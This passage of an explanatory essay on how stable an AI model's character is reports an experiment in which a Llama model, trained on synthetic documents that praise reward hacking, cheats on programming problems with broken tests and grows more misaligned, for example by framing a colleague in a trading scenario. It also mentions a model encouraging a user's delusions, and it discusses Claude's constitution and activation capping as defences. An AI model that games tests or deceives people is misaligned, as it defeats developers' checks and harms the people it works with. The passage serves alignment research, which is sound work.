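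Researchers trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and became more approving of its own cheating. Next, the researchers gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and rewarded it for passing.

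Jose and Stastny tested whether the new belief, like the prompt, would let models cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. They used situations such as one in which a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had read the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents apparently made the misalignment worse. A prompt saying that cheating was acceptable did prevent most of the misalignment in models that had not read the documents.

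Training documents could shape the model's later behaviour when they didn't conflict with an older association. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on documents which said that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned more in that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated cheating with bad character, from the vast amount of text in its earlier training, and that the new documents changed what it said without removing this association.

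This resembles persistence in people, as when the Tibetan monastics still feared losing a self they denied having. It also means that asking a model what it values may be a poor way to predict what it will do after its training changes. But Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of tasks, and more or better documents might have worked.

### Stability in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to make Claude stable partly by describing the character it should have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and is also used in training. In it, Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status. Fortune (2026) reports that the company nevertheless says it cares about Claude's "psychological security", for Claude's sake and because insecurity might affect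 its judgement and safety.

A digest, also called *Claude's Constitution*, summarises the approach as basing Claude's stability on its values rather than on metaphysical certainty. Suppose a user spends an hour arguing that Claude is only a text predictor, or that it has a hidden true self, and then asks for help with a forged invoice. Claude should be able to leave open the question of what it is and still refuse, because the reasons against forgery don't depend on the answer. Anna's reason for volunteering could survive her loss of faith in the same way. In effect, Anthropic is trying to keep Claude's view of its own nature from becoming an organizing value concept.

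The approach is meant to keep the model stable by relying on its values, so it offers less protection when someone attacks those values, for example by persuading the model that honesty is worthless.

The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a different concern, that the constitution attributes a sense of self, discomfort and wellbeing to Claude. Describing a secure character might help even if Claude has none of these, since models learn characters from text. But it could backfire if the talk of a self also led to other traits, as the claim to be conscious seems to have done in GPT-4.1.

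There is little direct evidence that the approach works. Anthropic gave four Claude models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed it. Agreement would prove little, because Anthropic trains Claude on the document, and the Llama model also endorsed what its documents said about cheating. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues, who found that the benefits of training on documents about good behaviour often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests. Jose and Stastny also point out that developers probably train on constitutions at a much larger scale than their experiment did, which may be more effective.

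Lu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a character can be stabilised. They prevented the internal activity of Qwen and Llama from moving further from the assistant character than a set limit. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned the models a dangerous role, without making the models worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI sentience with the limit in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. Because the method acted directly on internal activity, we can infer little from it about whether a written description of a secure character would have the same effect.

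To test the constitution, Anthropic could train two versions of Claude that were identical except that one was trained on the full document and the other on a copy without the passages on stability. Researchers would challenge each version at length about its nature and values, then give it ordinary work in which it had a chance to deceive someone. If the version trained with the passages behaved better, this would be evidence that they affect what Claude does as well as what it says about itself.
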